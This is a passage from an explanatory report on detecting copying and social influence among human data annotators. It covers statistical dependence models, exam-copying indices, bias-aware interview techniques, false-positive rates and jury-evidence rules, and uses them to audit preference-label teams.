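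That still doesn't show that 878 pairs copied. Some photos showed geese or grebes, which did not count as ducks. If many people thought a grebe was a duck, they would have made the same mistakes without any contact. PROCAP may have detected this shared misconception rather than copying, and treating either as dependence would improve the labels.

More data does not make up for a poor baseline. In one simulation, three of the ten raters sometimes gave the same random guess. With the uniform baseline, PROCAP became less likely to identify exactly the right pairs when the number of items grew to 1,000, probably because even small differences between the raters and the model then looked like copying.

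A large group of dependent raters can also distort the baseline. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, applied the Dawid-Skene model to 13 AI agents answering multiple-choice questions. Six used the same underlying model and tended to make the same mistakes. The Dawid-Skene result matched this group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. Because the six agreed with each other, Dawid-Skene rated them the most reliable and measured the better agents against them. These were AI agents, but the same arithmetic applies to people who copy.

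Knowing each rater's true accuracy would not prevent such errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example of three AI judges, two of which tend to agree even when they are wrong. A method that uses the correct error rate for each judge but assumes the judges err independently picks the wrong label, because it counts the pair's agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

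An auditor can guard against a bad baseline by testing it on pairs of raters who could not have influenced each other, such as people at different companies who labeled the same items. If PROCAP flags 40% of these pairs, the baseline is wrong or the raters share something other than contact, so a similar rate within Ana's team would not show that its members influenced each other. The auditor should also choose the baseline before seeing how many people it implicates, ideally by checking which version best predicts the answers to items whose true label is known.

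With a suitable baseline, PROCAP can find real copying. Song and colleagues also tried it on the product ratings from KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, after converting the ten-point scores into four categories and treating scores within one point as the same. With the more flexible baselines, the known copying groups stood out despite some false alarms. The average rater had scored almost all 20 products, so a small number of shared items can be enough to detect copying when people copy nearly everything.

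### Who copied whom

*H* is the same whichever annotator comes first, so it cannot show whether Ana followed Ben or Ben followed Ana. It would also be high if both followed Chloe or asked the same chatbot about the items.

Comparing several pairs doesn't solve this. Suppose Ana and Chloe each copy Ben on a random half of the items. The value of *H* is then 0.5 for Ana and Ben, 0.5 for Ben and Chloe, and 0.25 for Ana and Chloe, who share an answer only when both have copied Ben. All three values are the same if Ben instead copies Ana on half the items and Chloe copies Ben on half, so they can't show whether the opinions started with Ben or he passed them on from Ana.

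Timestamps can help distinguish copying from shared judgement if the order of labeling varies. Suppose a random queue decides whether Ana or Ben gets an item first. They agree on 90% of the items that Ana labeled first and 70% of those that Ben labeled first, with 200 items in each group. If they only thought alike, the order should make no difference. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance and suggests that Ben often follows Ana. The comparison is much weaker if raters choose their own order, because Ana may start with the easy items. It also assumes that Ben could see Ana's label.

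Shared unusual errors are better evidence of copying than shared right answers. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses this idea to detect copying between databases. In its example, five databases list the employers of five researchers, and two of the databases have copied from a third. A majority vote then gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. The copying can be detected because the three databases list the same wrong employers, and independent sources would rarely make the same mistake when many wrong answers are possible.

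Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes half its answers from the other source. Under Dong and colleagues' formulas, two independent sources give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of items, while a source and its copier do so on 10.2%. Each shared error multiplies the odds of copying versus independence by about 25. A shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.1, and a disagreement halves them.

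This clue is much weaker for preference labels, because a choice between two responses leaves only one wrong answer. With the other numbers unchanged, a shared error then makes copying only three times as likely. If the raters also wrote down their reasons, as raters did for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an auditor may learn more from those. If Ana and Ben both praise a response for a statistic it doesn't contain, they probably did not make that mistake independently.

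Shared errors can reveal copying without showing who copied whom. *Data Fusion*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, describes a later version of their method that calculates a separate probability for each direction. It uses the fact that copied answers are about as accurate as the source's, which may be much better or worse than the copier's own work. In one example, two databases are 97% and 60% accurate and agree on three of five entries, all correct. The method calculates that the less accurate database is more than three times as likely to have copied the other as the reverse, but it still puts the probability that they are independent at 92% because they share no errors.

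An informal version of this comparison can be badly misleading when there are only two options. Suppose Ana is 90% accurate, Ben is 70% accurate, and they work independently. They will both be right on about 95% of the items where they agree, and Ben will be right on only about 21% of the items where they disagree. Any two independent raters with these accuracies would produce this pattern, even though it looks as if Ben does well only when he copies Ana.

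**Exam-copying indices** deal with a similar problem. Most of them count the identical answers of a suspected copier and a suspected source, and ask whether there are too many to be a coincidence. One of the best known is Wollack's omega, which Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, compared with a rival index using school exams in Colombia. In the version they found most effective, the source's answers are taken as fixed and the index is

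ω = (actual matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation of the matches

The expected number comes from a model of how likely someone of the suspected copier's ability is to choose each of the source's answers. Omega treats the two people differently, so the result can indicate that Ben copied Ana without indicating that Ana copied Ben. Even so, omega is not a reliable way to tell who copied whom, as a simplified example shows.

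Ana and Ben label 100 items with known answers. Ana gets 90 right and Ben gets 70 right, and their labels match on 76 items, including eight of Ana's ten mistakes. If Ben worked alone, with a 70% chance of being right on each item, we would expect him to match 66 of Ana's labels, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The ten extra matches give an omega of 2.2. If we treat Ana as the suspected copier, we again expect 66 matches, but the standard deviation is only 3 because a more accurate rater is more predictable, so omega rises to 3.3. The evidence looks stronger against Ana, but the same labels would give the same result if Ben had done all the copying.

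So omega is most useful when other evidence has already identified the likely source. In an exam, that evidence might be the seating plan. For raters, it could be an access log showing that Ben opened Ana's labels and she never opened his.

Other indices count only shared mistakes. According to *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (Lewis and Thayer, 1998), the Educational Testing Service used one of these, the K-index, to assess unusual agreement between two test takers' wrong answers. Such an index would miss people who copied a colleague who was always right, because there would be no shared mistakes to count.

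Romero and colleagues warn that an index can mislead if its model of how people answer is wrong. *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index* found that omega produced too many false positives when the suspected copier had low ability. A rating team should therefore be careful about using omega to test struggling new hires for copying.

Testing every pair of raters for copying also produces false accusations. A CRAN package for the statistical language R tests each possible pair of source and copier, and by default flags results that would occur 5% of the time by chance. A team of 20 raters has 380 such pairs, counting each direction separately, so about 19 would be flagged even if nobody copied. Dividing the threshold by 380 would correct for the number of tests, but the auditor would then miss all but the most blatant copying.

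When an index flags an unusually large share of the students in one room for possible copying, Colombia's examiners have everyone in the room retake the exam under closer supervision. A company with uncertain results could likewise ask a whole team to label new items separately, which would produce better evidence without accusing anyone.

### When there is no correct answer

Most of these methods assume that labels can be wrong, which makes little sense when raters are reporting their own preferences. The Dawid-Skene model will still estimate a "true" label for each item, but this will mostly reflect what the majority likes. Raters who share an unusual taste will then appear to make the same mistakes.

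Suppose Ana and Ben both like short responses and have never met. Each matches the majority on 95% of the items where the majority prefers the shorter response, and on 65% of those where it prefers the longer one. If these items are equally common, each matches the majority 80% of the time, and a model that uses only this average predicts that they will agree on 68% of items. But they will agree on 72.5%, which gives an *H* of 0.14.

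The general Dawid-Skene model would not correct for an annotator's preference about length if the labels were "response 1" and "response 2", because the shorter response is equally likely to be in either position. An auditor can fix this by recoding the labels as "shorter" and "longer" before fitting the model. The same approach would work for caution, tone or any other quality, but only if the auditor has identified it.

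A newer method needs no true labels. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) try to find raters who copied their answers from a chatbot. Two raters who both use a chatbot will agree with each other, so they may score well on ordinary measures of agreement. The researchers instead check whether a rater's labels contain any information that the chatbot's labels do not.

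One test uses a chatbot to label the items, then groups the items that received the same label. Within each group, it compares how often a rater, Ben, agrees with his colleague Chloe about the same item with how often his label for one item matches hers for a different item. If Ben makes his own judgements, he should agree with Chloe more often when they label the same item. If he copies the chatbot, he gives every item in the group the same label, so the two rates are equal and his score is zero.

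Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4's labels, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured the chance that a real rater would score higher than a cheater, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The average was 0.85 for their method and 0.70 for a version that ignored GPT-4's labels. In the worst tenth of trials, their method scored 0.77 or below, and the other version scored 0.43 or below.

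These results may be better than an auditor would get in practice. The researchers knew which chatbot the cheaters had used and could ask it for labels themselves. When they used a different model, its answers often accounted for less of the agreement. The simulated cheaters also copied every answer, while real ones might copy only some.

Zhang and colleagues' method does suit the way companies collect preference labels, because it compares each rater with many colleagues instead of estimating a separate number for every pair. Each person in this dataset judged about 180 comparisons, which implies about 230 raters in all. A pair of raters would share only two or three items on average, far too few for PROCAP.

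An auditor could adapt their method to look for a forceful colleague by using Ana's labels instead of the chatbot's, although the researchers did not test this. Suppose Ana chose response 1 on 100 items, and a fresh panel prefers response 1 on 70 of them and response 2 on 30. Ben chose response 2 on 20 of the 100. If he used his own judgement, the panel should agree with him on more of those 20 items than chance would predict, perhaps 12. If he usually copied Ana and sometimes clicked the wrong button, the panel would prefer response 2 on only about six of the 20, the same 30% as on the other items.

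Reversing the comparison can suggest who copied whom. If Ben copied Ana's labels with some errors, hers should still help predict the panel's choices after we account for his, but his should add nothing after we account for hers. The comparison fails if Ben copied Ana perfectly every time, because their labels would be identical. It also may not show who copied whom if he copied her on half the items and thought carefully about the rest, because both sets of labels would then be informative.

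The labels also can't show whether a group that agrees unusually often is wrong. Berti-Equille, who helped develop the database method, later studied this problem with AI agents. In one test, she added agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Once they were the majority, a method that looked for shared errors failed because it treated their shared answer as correct and so found no errors. A method that used records of which agents shared an underlying model was unaffected. For human raters, the equivalent would be records of who worked together, who trained them and whose labels they could see.

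She then looked for a statistic, calculated from the answers alone, that would show whether reducing an agreeing group's influence would improve or worsen the results. The two she tried did barely better than chance across 2,852 combinations of agents and questions. When she knew the answers to as few as 20 questions, picking the single most accurate agent beat every method of combining answers on three of the four question sets. Preference labels have no answer key, so an auditor would need a fresh panel to provide that outside check.

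## Interviewing raters about influence

Label statistics can show that one rater often switches to another's answer, but not why. Asking the rater is only partly reliable, because people often don't know what changed their minds, and those who do may have good reasons to keep quiet.

### What an interview can add

Ben can help most by explaining how Ana's view influenced him. If he says that she pointed out an adult dose in response 2, the interviewer can check whether response 2 contains one. If he says he assumed that she had asked the client, he was deferring to her position, and whether that distorted the label depends on what the developer wanted from its raters.

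Ben can also describe pressure that no log would contain. A team lead might remark over lunch that the client hates long answers, or a colleague might phone him before he opens an item. The Guardian learned about domineering behavior in consensus meetings by talking to a rater. Raters sometimes admit misconduct too. In one case, 36 raters admitted copying each other's product ratings.

An interview is also a chance to find out whether Ben still holds the label he gave or only went along with it.

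### The order of the interview

The interviewer should talk to each rater alone, ideally on the day of the group's discussion. In a joint interview, a rater who swayed the labels could also sway the others' answers. The interviewer should not be the team lead or anyone else who decides on pay, and should not know which rater the statistical analysis flagged.

Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) recounts an experiment that shows why this ignorance matters. Earlier research had suggested that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues repeated the test, but led some experimenters to expect slower walking and others faster. Participants slowed down only when the experimenter expected it, and the times experimenters took by hand matched their expectations even more closely. Similarly, an interviewer who suspects Ana could prompt raters to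 complain about her, then read more into the complaints than the raters meant.

Before the interviewer asks any questions, the rater relabels some items in private, without seeing the earlier labels. These should include items on which the rater switched labels after discussion, discussed items on which the rater didn't switch, and items that nobody discussed. Suppose Ben switched from response 2 to response 1 on 20 items, and when relabeling them he goes back to response 2 on 14. Suppose he also changes about 20% of his labels on undiscussed items. If he had been convinced every time he switched, we would expect only about four reversals, so 14 reversals suggest that he often gave way without agreeing.

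The rater should know that colleagues will not see these new labels. Deutsch and Gerard, psychologists who studied conformity in the 1950s, predicted that people would feel less pressure to conform if nobody could trace a judgement back to them.

Relabeling comes first because people readily explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and give reasons for their choices. Four times each, participants were asked for a reason while seeing the response they had rejected presented as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate. If an interviewer shows Ben the group label and asks why he chose it, he will probably give a fluent reason even if he never preferred that response.

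Some of the explanations were still useful. Wu found that they fitted the response the person had originally chosen, even though the person had not reported the swap. Participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they explained their choices, so an interviewer should show both. The interviewer should also avoid misstating a rater's earlier label, because in older experiments of this kind, false information about a past choice changed people's later choices.

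After the relabeling, the interviewer asks open questions about how the rater reached the labels, then asks about specific items, and asks about other group members only at the end. Any of these questions can be worded in a way that suggests an answer.

| Stage | Question | Leading version |
|---|---|---|
| Open | How did you reach your labels in today's session? | How did the discussion change your labels? |
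| Open | What made some items harder than others? | Was it hard to disagree with the group? |
| Specific item | Here are both responses. What do you remember about deciding between them? | Why did you switch to response 1? |
| Specific item | What was your first label, if you remember? | You preferred response 2 at first, didn't you? |
| Specific item | Was there anything you thought about this item but didn't say? | Were you afraid to speak up? |
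| Outside the meeting | Did you hear anything about items like this one before or after the session? | Did your team lead tell you what to pick? |
| Other members | How much did each person's view, including your own, count in your final label? | Did Ana pressure you? |

For the last question, the rater could divide 100 chips among all the members, as Friedkin and colleagues' students did. This lets the interviewer ask about everyone equally without revealing whom the auditor suspects. Once the interviewer names Ana, Ben is likely to shape all his later answers around her.

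### Funnel debriefing

Psychologists call this move from broad to narrow questions funnel debriefing. It goes back at least to the early 1960s, when researchers wanted to know whether people could learn without noticing what they were learning. For example, an experimenter would say "good" whenever a participant began a sentence with "I" or "we". An interviewer would later ask the participant a series of questions to find out whether they had noticed the pattern.

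Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a graded interview modeled on one published by the psychologist Charles Spielberger in 1962. Participants had taken a dummy pill before receiving electric shocks of increasing strength. Some believed the pill would make their heart pound and their hands shake, and they tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame those symptoms only on the shocks. The interviewer asked these participants why they had taken more shock than average, then whether they had thought about the pill, and then whether it had occurred to them that the pill was causing physical effects. Finally, the interviewer explained the researchers' theory and asked whether they might have had thoughts like that. Only three of the 12 said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. Most thought the theory plausible for other people.

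Social psychologists now use such interviews mainly to check whether participants saw through a deception. In a survey of 77 social psychologists, 55% described some kind of funnel.

The funnel separates what people volunteer from what they concede when asked. If Ben brings up Ana's seniority in reply to the first open question, that is stronger evidence than if he agrees at the end that she may have swayed him. The interviewer should therefore record the stage at which each point came up. An auditor should leave out the final step of the pill interview, because telling Ben the theory about Ana invites him to confirm it and may start a rumor.

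### Influence that raters don't notice

Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their own behavior, they often work out a plausible cause instead of remembering the real one. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, almost everyone denied it had mattered.

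People also deny being influenced by each other. Latané and Darley ran many experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. They asked participants about this influence subtly, bluntly and in every other way they could think of, and participants kept denying it.

People can also report being influenced by something that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel, leaving a passage about a baby's messy crib out of some copies. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers were probably reporting a common assumption about what moves people.

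Raters might similarly assume that loud people get their way. An auditor can test for this by describing the members of Ana's group, without names, to raters who have never met them and asking who would be influential. If the outsiders' answers match those of Ana's colleagues, the colleagues may be repeating a stereotype. They may still be right, but their reports add little to what the outsiders could guess.

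Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately what influenced them when the cause was both noticeable and plausible. Ben can probably report that Ana argued with him for ten minutes, but he is less likely to know that he gave a harsher score because hers was already on the screen.

Their evidence has weaknesses, several of which they pointed out themselves. They mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 reassessment of the stockings study, makes the more basic objection that skeptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection was only ever supposed to reveal the process. On this view, a shopper might know she hesitated between two pairs without knowing why the last one appealed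 to her.

Both sides of this dispute would favor asking Ben what he noticed, what he considered and what Ana said, since he may know these things. Comparing labels from before and after the discussion is a better way to find out whether her remarks caused his label, and an experiment that randomly assigns which discussions she joins is better still.

### Influence that raters misremember

Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that closely resembles Ana's case. The researchers surveyed high school students on 30 issues, including whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, they formed groups of three students who agreed about busing and added a fourth, a confederate prepared with arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it.

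Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and warned that the answers would be checked against the survey. Students who had not joined the discussion remembered accurately. The former supporters recalled, on average, that they had been against busing all along. None of the students said the discussion had changed their position.

A group can be swayed by one persuasive member and sincerely deny it. If this happened to Ana's colleagues, asking them whether she changed their minds would be useless, and only private labels from before the discussion would show that she had. Interviews can still help if the auditor compares those labels with what raters remember. If Ben's private label was response 2 but he is sure he always preferred response 1, he has probably accepted Ana's view rather than just gone along with it. Or he may have a poor memory, which the auditor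 can check by asking him to recall his labels on items that nobody discussed.

People also lose track of where an idea came from. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging as he walked around the room. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Many said the idea had simply come to them, and fewer than a third mentioned his hint even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a different, useless hint, and all of them credited that one instead. A rater could similarly credit Chloe with a point that came from Ana, particularly if Chloe repeated it.

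Raters who talk about the session afterwards are more likely to make this kind of mistake. When the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh was murdered in 2003, witnesses waiting to be interviewed discussed what they had seen despite instructions not to, so a detail in one witness's statement could have come from another. Interviewing the whole group on the same day gives raters less time to talk, and the interviewer can ask whether colleagues have already discussed the interviews.

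### Influence that raters don't admit

Asch (1952), in *Effects of Group Pressure upon the Modification and Distortion of Judgments*, investigated why people resist or yield when a group contradicts plain facts. In his main experiment, 123 students judged the lengths of lines, each in a group where everyone else was a confederate. On 12 trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with it about a third of the time, though roughly a quarter of them never did.

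Asch interviewed each student immediately afterwards and asked 58 of them how often they had given the group's answer instead of their own first choice. Those who had never yielded were nearly all accurate. Of the others, all but two underestimated, and the average shortfall was four. One student who had yielded ten times answered, "Two times, to be precise."

Poor memory doesn't seem to explain why students understated their yielding. When Asch asked 49 other students how often they had disagreed with the group, their answers were off by less than one on average. He thought most of the students who understated their yielding did not want to admit it, and they did speak more openly after he explained the experiment. He also asked students who had yielded at least six times to look at some of the lines again, and this time they judged the lines correctly. The second look revealed more than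 the conversation had, which is another reason to begin with private relabeling.

The interviews were still worth doing, because students who had yielded at the same rate gave quite different reasons. Some had decided that so many people couldn't be wrong, while others knew what they saw but did not want to stand out. For an auditor, the first reason resembles mistaken deference to the group and the second resembles pressure, a difference that the students' answers during the experiment could not have shown on their own.

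People are also reluctant to say who told them something. In an experiment with 624 psychology students, a confederate met half of them in the hallway and told them the study's secret. When later asked about prior information, these students averaged 1.21 on a scale from 1 (no admission) to 5 (full admission), compared with 1.10 for the rest. A follow-up with 139 students appealed more strongly to their honesty. Of the 69 who had been told the secret, 36 clearly showed they knew about the deception, but students still rarely admitted that someone had told them. An interviewer may therefore learn more by asking Ben what he had heard about an item than by asking who said it.

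The follow-up also offered some students extra course credit for working out the study's purpose. These students revealed more awareness of the deception, but admitted less often that they had been tipped off. Paying raters to report influence could likewise make them less likely to admit it, and might also encourage invented reports. Written questions may help slightly. In the larger experiment, students showed somewhat more awareness on a computer questionnaire than in a face-to-face interview, though they were no more likely to admit to the tip-off.

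When the researchers asked 456 other students what would affect their willingness to speak up in such situations, 39% mentioned losing their credit or payment and 35% mentioned getting someone else into trouble. Raters have much more to lose than course credit. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the Guardian's report, in which several of Google's raters asked for anonymity, including one who feared professional reprisal. The rater who described bullying in consensus meetings still worked for the contractor, GlobalLogic, which had been laying people off since the start of the year.

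A rater who would speak to a journalist only anonymously is unlikely to tell a manager that the team lead bullies people. Before the interview, the company should promise that the answers will not affect pay or future work, and set confidentiality rules that make the promise believable. An interviewer from outside the company would also help. Even then, if a team that has just lost colleagues to layoffs reports no problems, that is very weak evidence that nothing happened.

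### Coding the answers

Two people should read the transcripts separately and sort the answers into categories fixed in advance. Useful categories are reports of no influence, correcting a mistake, being persuaded by an argument, deferring to someone's position, giving way to end a disagreement, copying, and not knowing. The coders should also note whether the rater volunteered the information and whether it followed a leading question.

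Neither coder should know the label statistics or which annotator is under suspicion because of them. Doyen and colleagues' experiment suggests that expectations can affect what people record as well as how they question others. Replacing names with letters and mixing in transcripts from groups that nobody suspects both help. Someone other than the coders should also remove job titles, because coders who read "B told me to change it, and she's my lead" would know whom to suspect. That person could replace every senior title with "a senior colleague".

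In an invented set of 40 interviews, both coders find influence in eight, neither finds it in 26, and they disagree about six, with each coder finding influence in three of those. They agree on 85% of the interviews. Given how often each coder finds influence, they would agree on about 60% by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.62. That is respectable but not high, so the auditor should check whether the conclusion changes when all six disputed interviews are counted as showing influence, and when none are.

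A third coder who hasn't seen the first two coders' answers can decide those six. The first two shouldn't settle them by talking until they agree, because one might sway the other. The auditor should keep all the original codes.

### Treating the suspected member fairly

The interviewer should ask Ana the same questions, in the same order, as everyone else. She may know things her colleagues don't, for example that a designer asked her to pass on a change in the guidelines. She may also be unaware of her influence, since others might copy her because she is senior, even if she did nothing to encourage it.

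If the findings point to one annotator, she should hear them and have a chance to respond before anyone acts on them. The auditor can describe a pattern without revealing who reported it, for example by saying that colleagues often changed their labels after she mentioned the client. A general complaint such as "People find you domineering" gives her nothing specific to answer. The auditor should also check whether colleagues hold her to a different standard by comparing what they say about her with what they say about others who argue just as much.

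### What a report is worth

Suppose that one member swayed 10% of a company's groups. Interviews detect influence in 40% of those groups, and wrongly report it in 5% of the rest. These rates are illustrative, but the low detection rate seems reasonable given how many people in the experiments failed to notice or admit what had influenced them. For 1,000 groups, the results would be:

| | Interviews report influence | Interviews report none | Total |
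|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not swayed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

Of the 85 groups with a positive report, 40 were swayed, so a positive report raises the probability that a group was swayed from 10% to 47%. Of the 915 groups with a negative report, 60 were swayed, so a negative report lowers the probability only slightly, to 6.6%. A positive report is a good reason to investigate, but 45 of the 85 are false, so punishing someone on that basis alone would be wrong more often than right.

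Leading questions make these numbers worse even if they uncover more cases. If they raised the detection rate to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 30%, a positive report would mean only an 18% chance that the group had been swayed.

How much an interview answer reveals depends on the wording of the question. Asch asked 107 students whether they had felt tempted to answer as the group did. Of those who had yielded on at least three trials, 85% said yes, but so did 45% of those who had yielded less often or never. If the probability of influence starts at the same 10%, a yes would raise it to only 17%, while a no would lower it to 3%. A broad question like this is therefore better for ruling influence out than for confirming it. A no from a rater would probably be weaker evidence against influence than a no from one of Asch's students, who could plainly see that the group was contradicting them.

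An auditor can estimate the false-alarm rate by including items on which influence was impossible, such as those the rater labeled alone or discussed while Ana was absent. If 15% of raters say Ana affected their label on those items, the false-alarm rate is well above 5%. The detection rate is harder to estimate because the auditor would need cases where influence certainly occurred.

Reports from several colleagues can be much stronger evidence than a report from one. Suppose the 40% and 5% apply to each of four colleagues, and the auditor requires at least two of them to report influence. This would happen in about 52% of swayed groups and 1.4% of the others, and would raise the probability that a group was swayed from 10% to about 81%. But the calculation assumes the four reports are independent. If Ben and Chloe complained to each other about Ana before their interviews, the second report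 may add almost nothing to the first.

### Combining interviews with the labels

The auditor should write down what the labels show before reading the interview results, and the coders should finish coding the interviews before they see the labels. Otherwise, each will tend to interpret one set of evidence in light of the other, and agreement between the labels and the interviews will mean less.

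The 10% starting point is for a group we know nothing else about. If Ana's colleagues switched to her label unusually often and a fresh panel then sided with their original labels, the starting probability might be 50%. With the illustrative rates above, a positive interview would raise it to 89%, and a negative one would lower it to 39%. The 50% has to be a judgement about all the label evidence, not one minus a p-value.

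When the labels indicate influence but the raters deny it, the auditor should usually give more weight to the labels. Goethals and Reckman's students denied a change that the researchers had recorded, and Asch's students played down how much they had yielded. But if the raters deny influence, the auditor can say only that Ana's colleagues moved towards her labels, not whether she persuaded or pressured them. That difference matters if the label's purpose allows persuasion.

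In the reverse case, raters describe pressure but the labels look normal. Ana may have tried to pressure people and failed, there may have been too few items to detect an effect, or the pressure may have come at a briefing before anyone gave a private label. Ben may also have a grudge. The auditor should use his account to decide what to check next. If he says that Ana insists on short answers, the auditor can give a fresh panel the items on which the responses differ most in length and see whether her group prefers short answers more than the panel does. If it doesn't, the auditor has no reason to change the labels, but the company should still deal with a complaint of bullying.

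Sometimes raters agree Ana influenced them and say she gave good reasons, while the fresh panel finds the resulting labels worse. The auditor can then compare those reasons with the responses and with any notes the raters wrote before the discussion. If Ben says Ana spotted a wrong dose and the response does contain one, the panel may have missed it. If it doesn't, Ana may have misread the response and convinced Ben in good faith, or Ben may have thought of the reason during the interview.

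## Checking for influence without damaging independence

An audit can change how raters label. Suppose the auditor asks Ben to recheck 20 items, all of which he labeled differently from his group. He will probably notice the pattern, and because each item has only two possible labels, he will also know what his colleagues chose. Mixing in items on which everyone agreed makes their choices harder to guess.

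Raters can also infer from an auditor's questions which opinions are under suspicion. If the auditor keeps asking about length, raters may decide that their preference for short responses is a problem and start choosing longer ones, even if they formed that preference on their own. The group's labels would then move away from Ana's, and the auditor could mistake this for proof that she had been influencing the other raters.

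Honest dissenters have the most to lose from checks on agreement and influence. The vendor for *HelpSteer2* removed ratings by people who agreed too little with others, while an influence audit looks for dissenters who win others over. A rater can most easily avoid both by no longer disagreeing. In one version of the earlier example, a fresh panel of independent raters sided with rater 4 on 10 of the 12 items on which he won his group over. If fear of an audit had kept him quiet, the group would have kept 10 labels that most of the panel thought were wrong.

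The audit's files are also a risk because they list who dissented, who complained and who talks to whom. A manager could use them to identify a union organizer or the person who reported a team lead.

A company can measure some of these effects by starting the audit in a random half of its groups and comparing how often raters dissent in the two halves.

### False suspicion at scale

Suppose a company tests every member of 100 five-person groups for unusual influence, and flags any result that would occur 5% of the time by chance. If nobody has unusual influence, the test will still flag about 25 of the 500 people. (Fisher's exact test flags somewhat fewer when each person has only a few items.) Those 25 people would belong to about 23 different groups, so nearly a quarter of the groups would appear to have an unusually influential member. If the company repeats the test every month on new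 items, it will wrongly flag about 46% of these raters at least once in a year.

Suppose that 10 of the 500 sway their groups, and the test detects 80% of such people. It will flag eight of them along with 24 or 25 colleagues who don't sway their groups, so about three in four flags will be wrong.

A much stricter threshold would flag few innocent raters but miss most real cases. Dividing 5% by 500 gives a threshold of 0.01%. Rater 4 won 12 of his 20 lone dissents, a result with a p-value of about 0.06%. That was strong evidence when his group was the only one examined, but it would not meet the stricter threshold.

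The company could instead repeat the same test on the flagged people with new items. About six of the ten influential members would fail both times, along with about one innocent person. Nobody outside the audit should learn who was flagged until the second result is in. The second test removes only errors due to chance, so the auditor still needs a fresh panel to judge the labels of anyone who fails twice.

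### What courts may ask jurors

Courts face a similar conflict. One juror may have distorted a verdict, but jurors may speak less freely if they expect someone to question them about their deliberations later. When a US federal court examines whether a verdict is valid, Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b), which Congress adopted in 1975, bars jurors from testifying about what anyone said or did during deliberations, what affected any juror's vote, or how any juror reasoned. The rule makes exceptions for outside information, outside influence and mistakes on the verdict form.

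| Question to a juror | Under the federal rule | Similar question to a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone bring in a newspaper article about the case? | Allowed if the article was prejudicial | Did you see another team's labels for this item? |
| Did an outsider offer you money? | Allowed | Did anyone outside the group tell you what to choose? |
| Does the form show the verdict you agreed on? | Allowed | Does the record show the label you submitted? |
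| Did the foreman bully people who disagreed? | Not allowed | Did anyone put pressure on the group? |
| Why did you change your vote? | Not allowed | Why did you switch? |

In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court gave three main reasons for the rule. It encourages full discussion, protects jurors from harassment by the losing side, and makes verdicts final. To preserve these benefits, courts have refused to hear even jurors' evidence that a jury decided by a game of chance, averaged its members' figures to set damages, or included people who were drunk or on drugs during the trial.

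The Supreme Court counted 42 American jurisdictions that follow the federal rule and nine that follow a looser version called the Iowa rule. Under the Iowa rule, jurors may describe events in the jury room, partly because other jurors can confirm them, but may not testify about their own thoughts.

Courts scrutinize outside influence on jurors much more closely. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), a man suggested to a juror during a tax evasion trial that the juror could profit from a verdict for the defendant. The juror told the judge, who consulted the prosecutors, and an FBI agent questioned the juror before the trial ended. The defense learned of this from a newspaper after the conviction. The Supreme Court held that judges must presume private contact with a juror about a case to be harmful unless the government shows otherwise, and that both sides must take part in a hearing on the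 contact. It also objected to the FBI investigation, because a juror must be able to work without anyone "looking over his shoulder".

Two years later, in *Remmer v. United States* (1956), the Court ordered a new trial. The juror had refused to discuss the case with the man and had reported him, and the lower court found that the FBI interview had not affected the juror. But the juror never learned during the trial what the FBI had concluded, and on the drive home afterwards he told another juror that he had been under "a terrific pressure". The Court decided that nobody, including the juror, could say that the whole episode had not affected him. An auditor can avoid putting raters under similar pressure by waiting until they have finished the items in question, explaining whose conduct is under review, and telling them when the inquiry is over.

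*Peña-Rodriguez* created an exception for racial bias. After a Colorado jury convicted Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez of harassment and unlawful sexual contact, two jurors stayed behind to tell his lawyer that another juror, a former law enforcement officer, had said he thought the defendant was guilty because "Mexican men take whatever they want". The trial judge acknowledged the apparent bias but refused a new trial because Colorado's version of Rule 606(b) barred the evidence.

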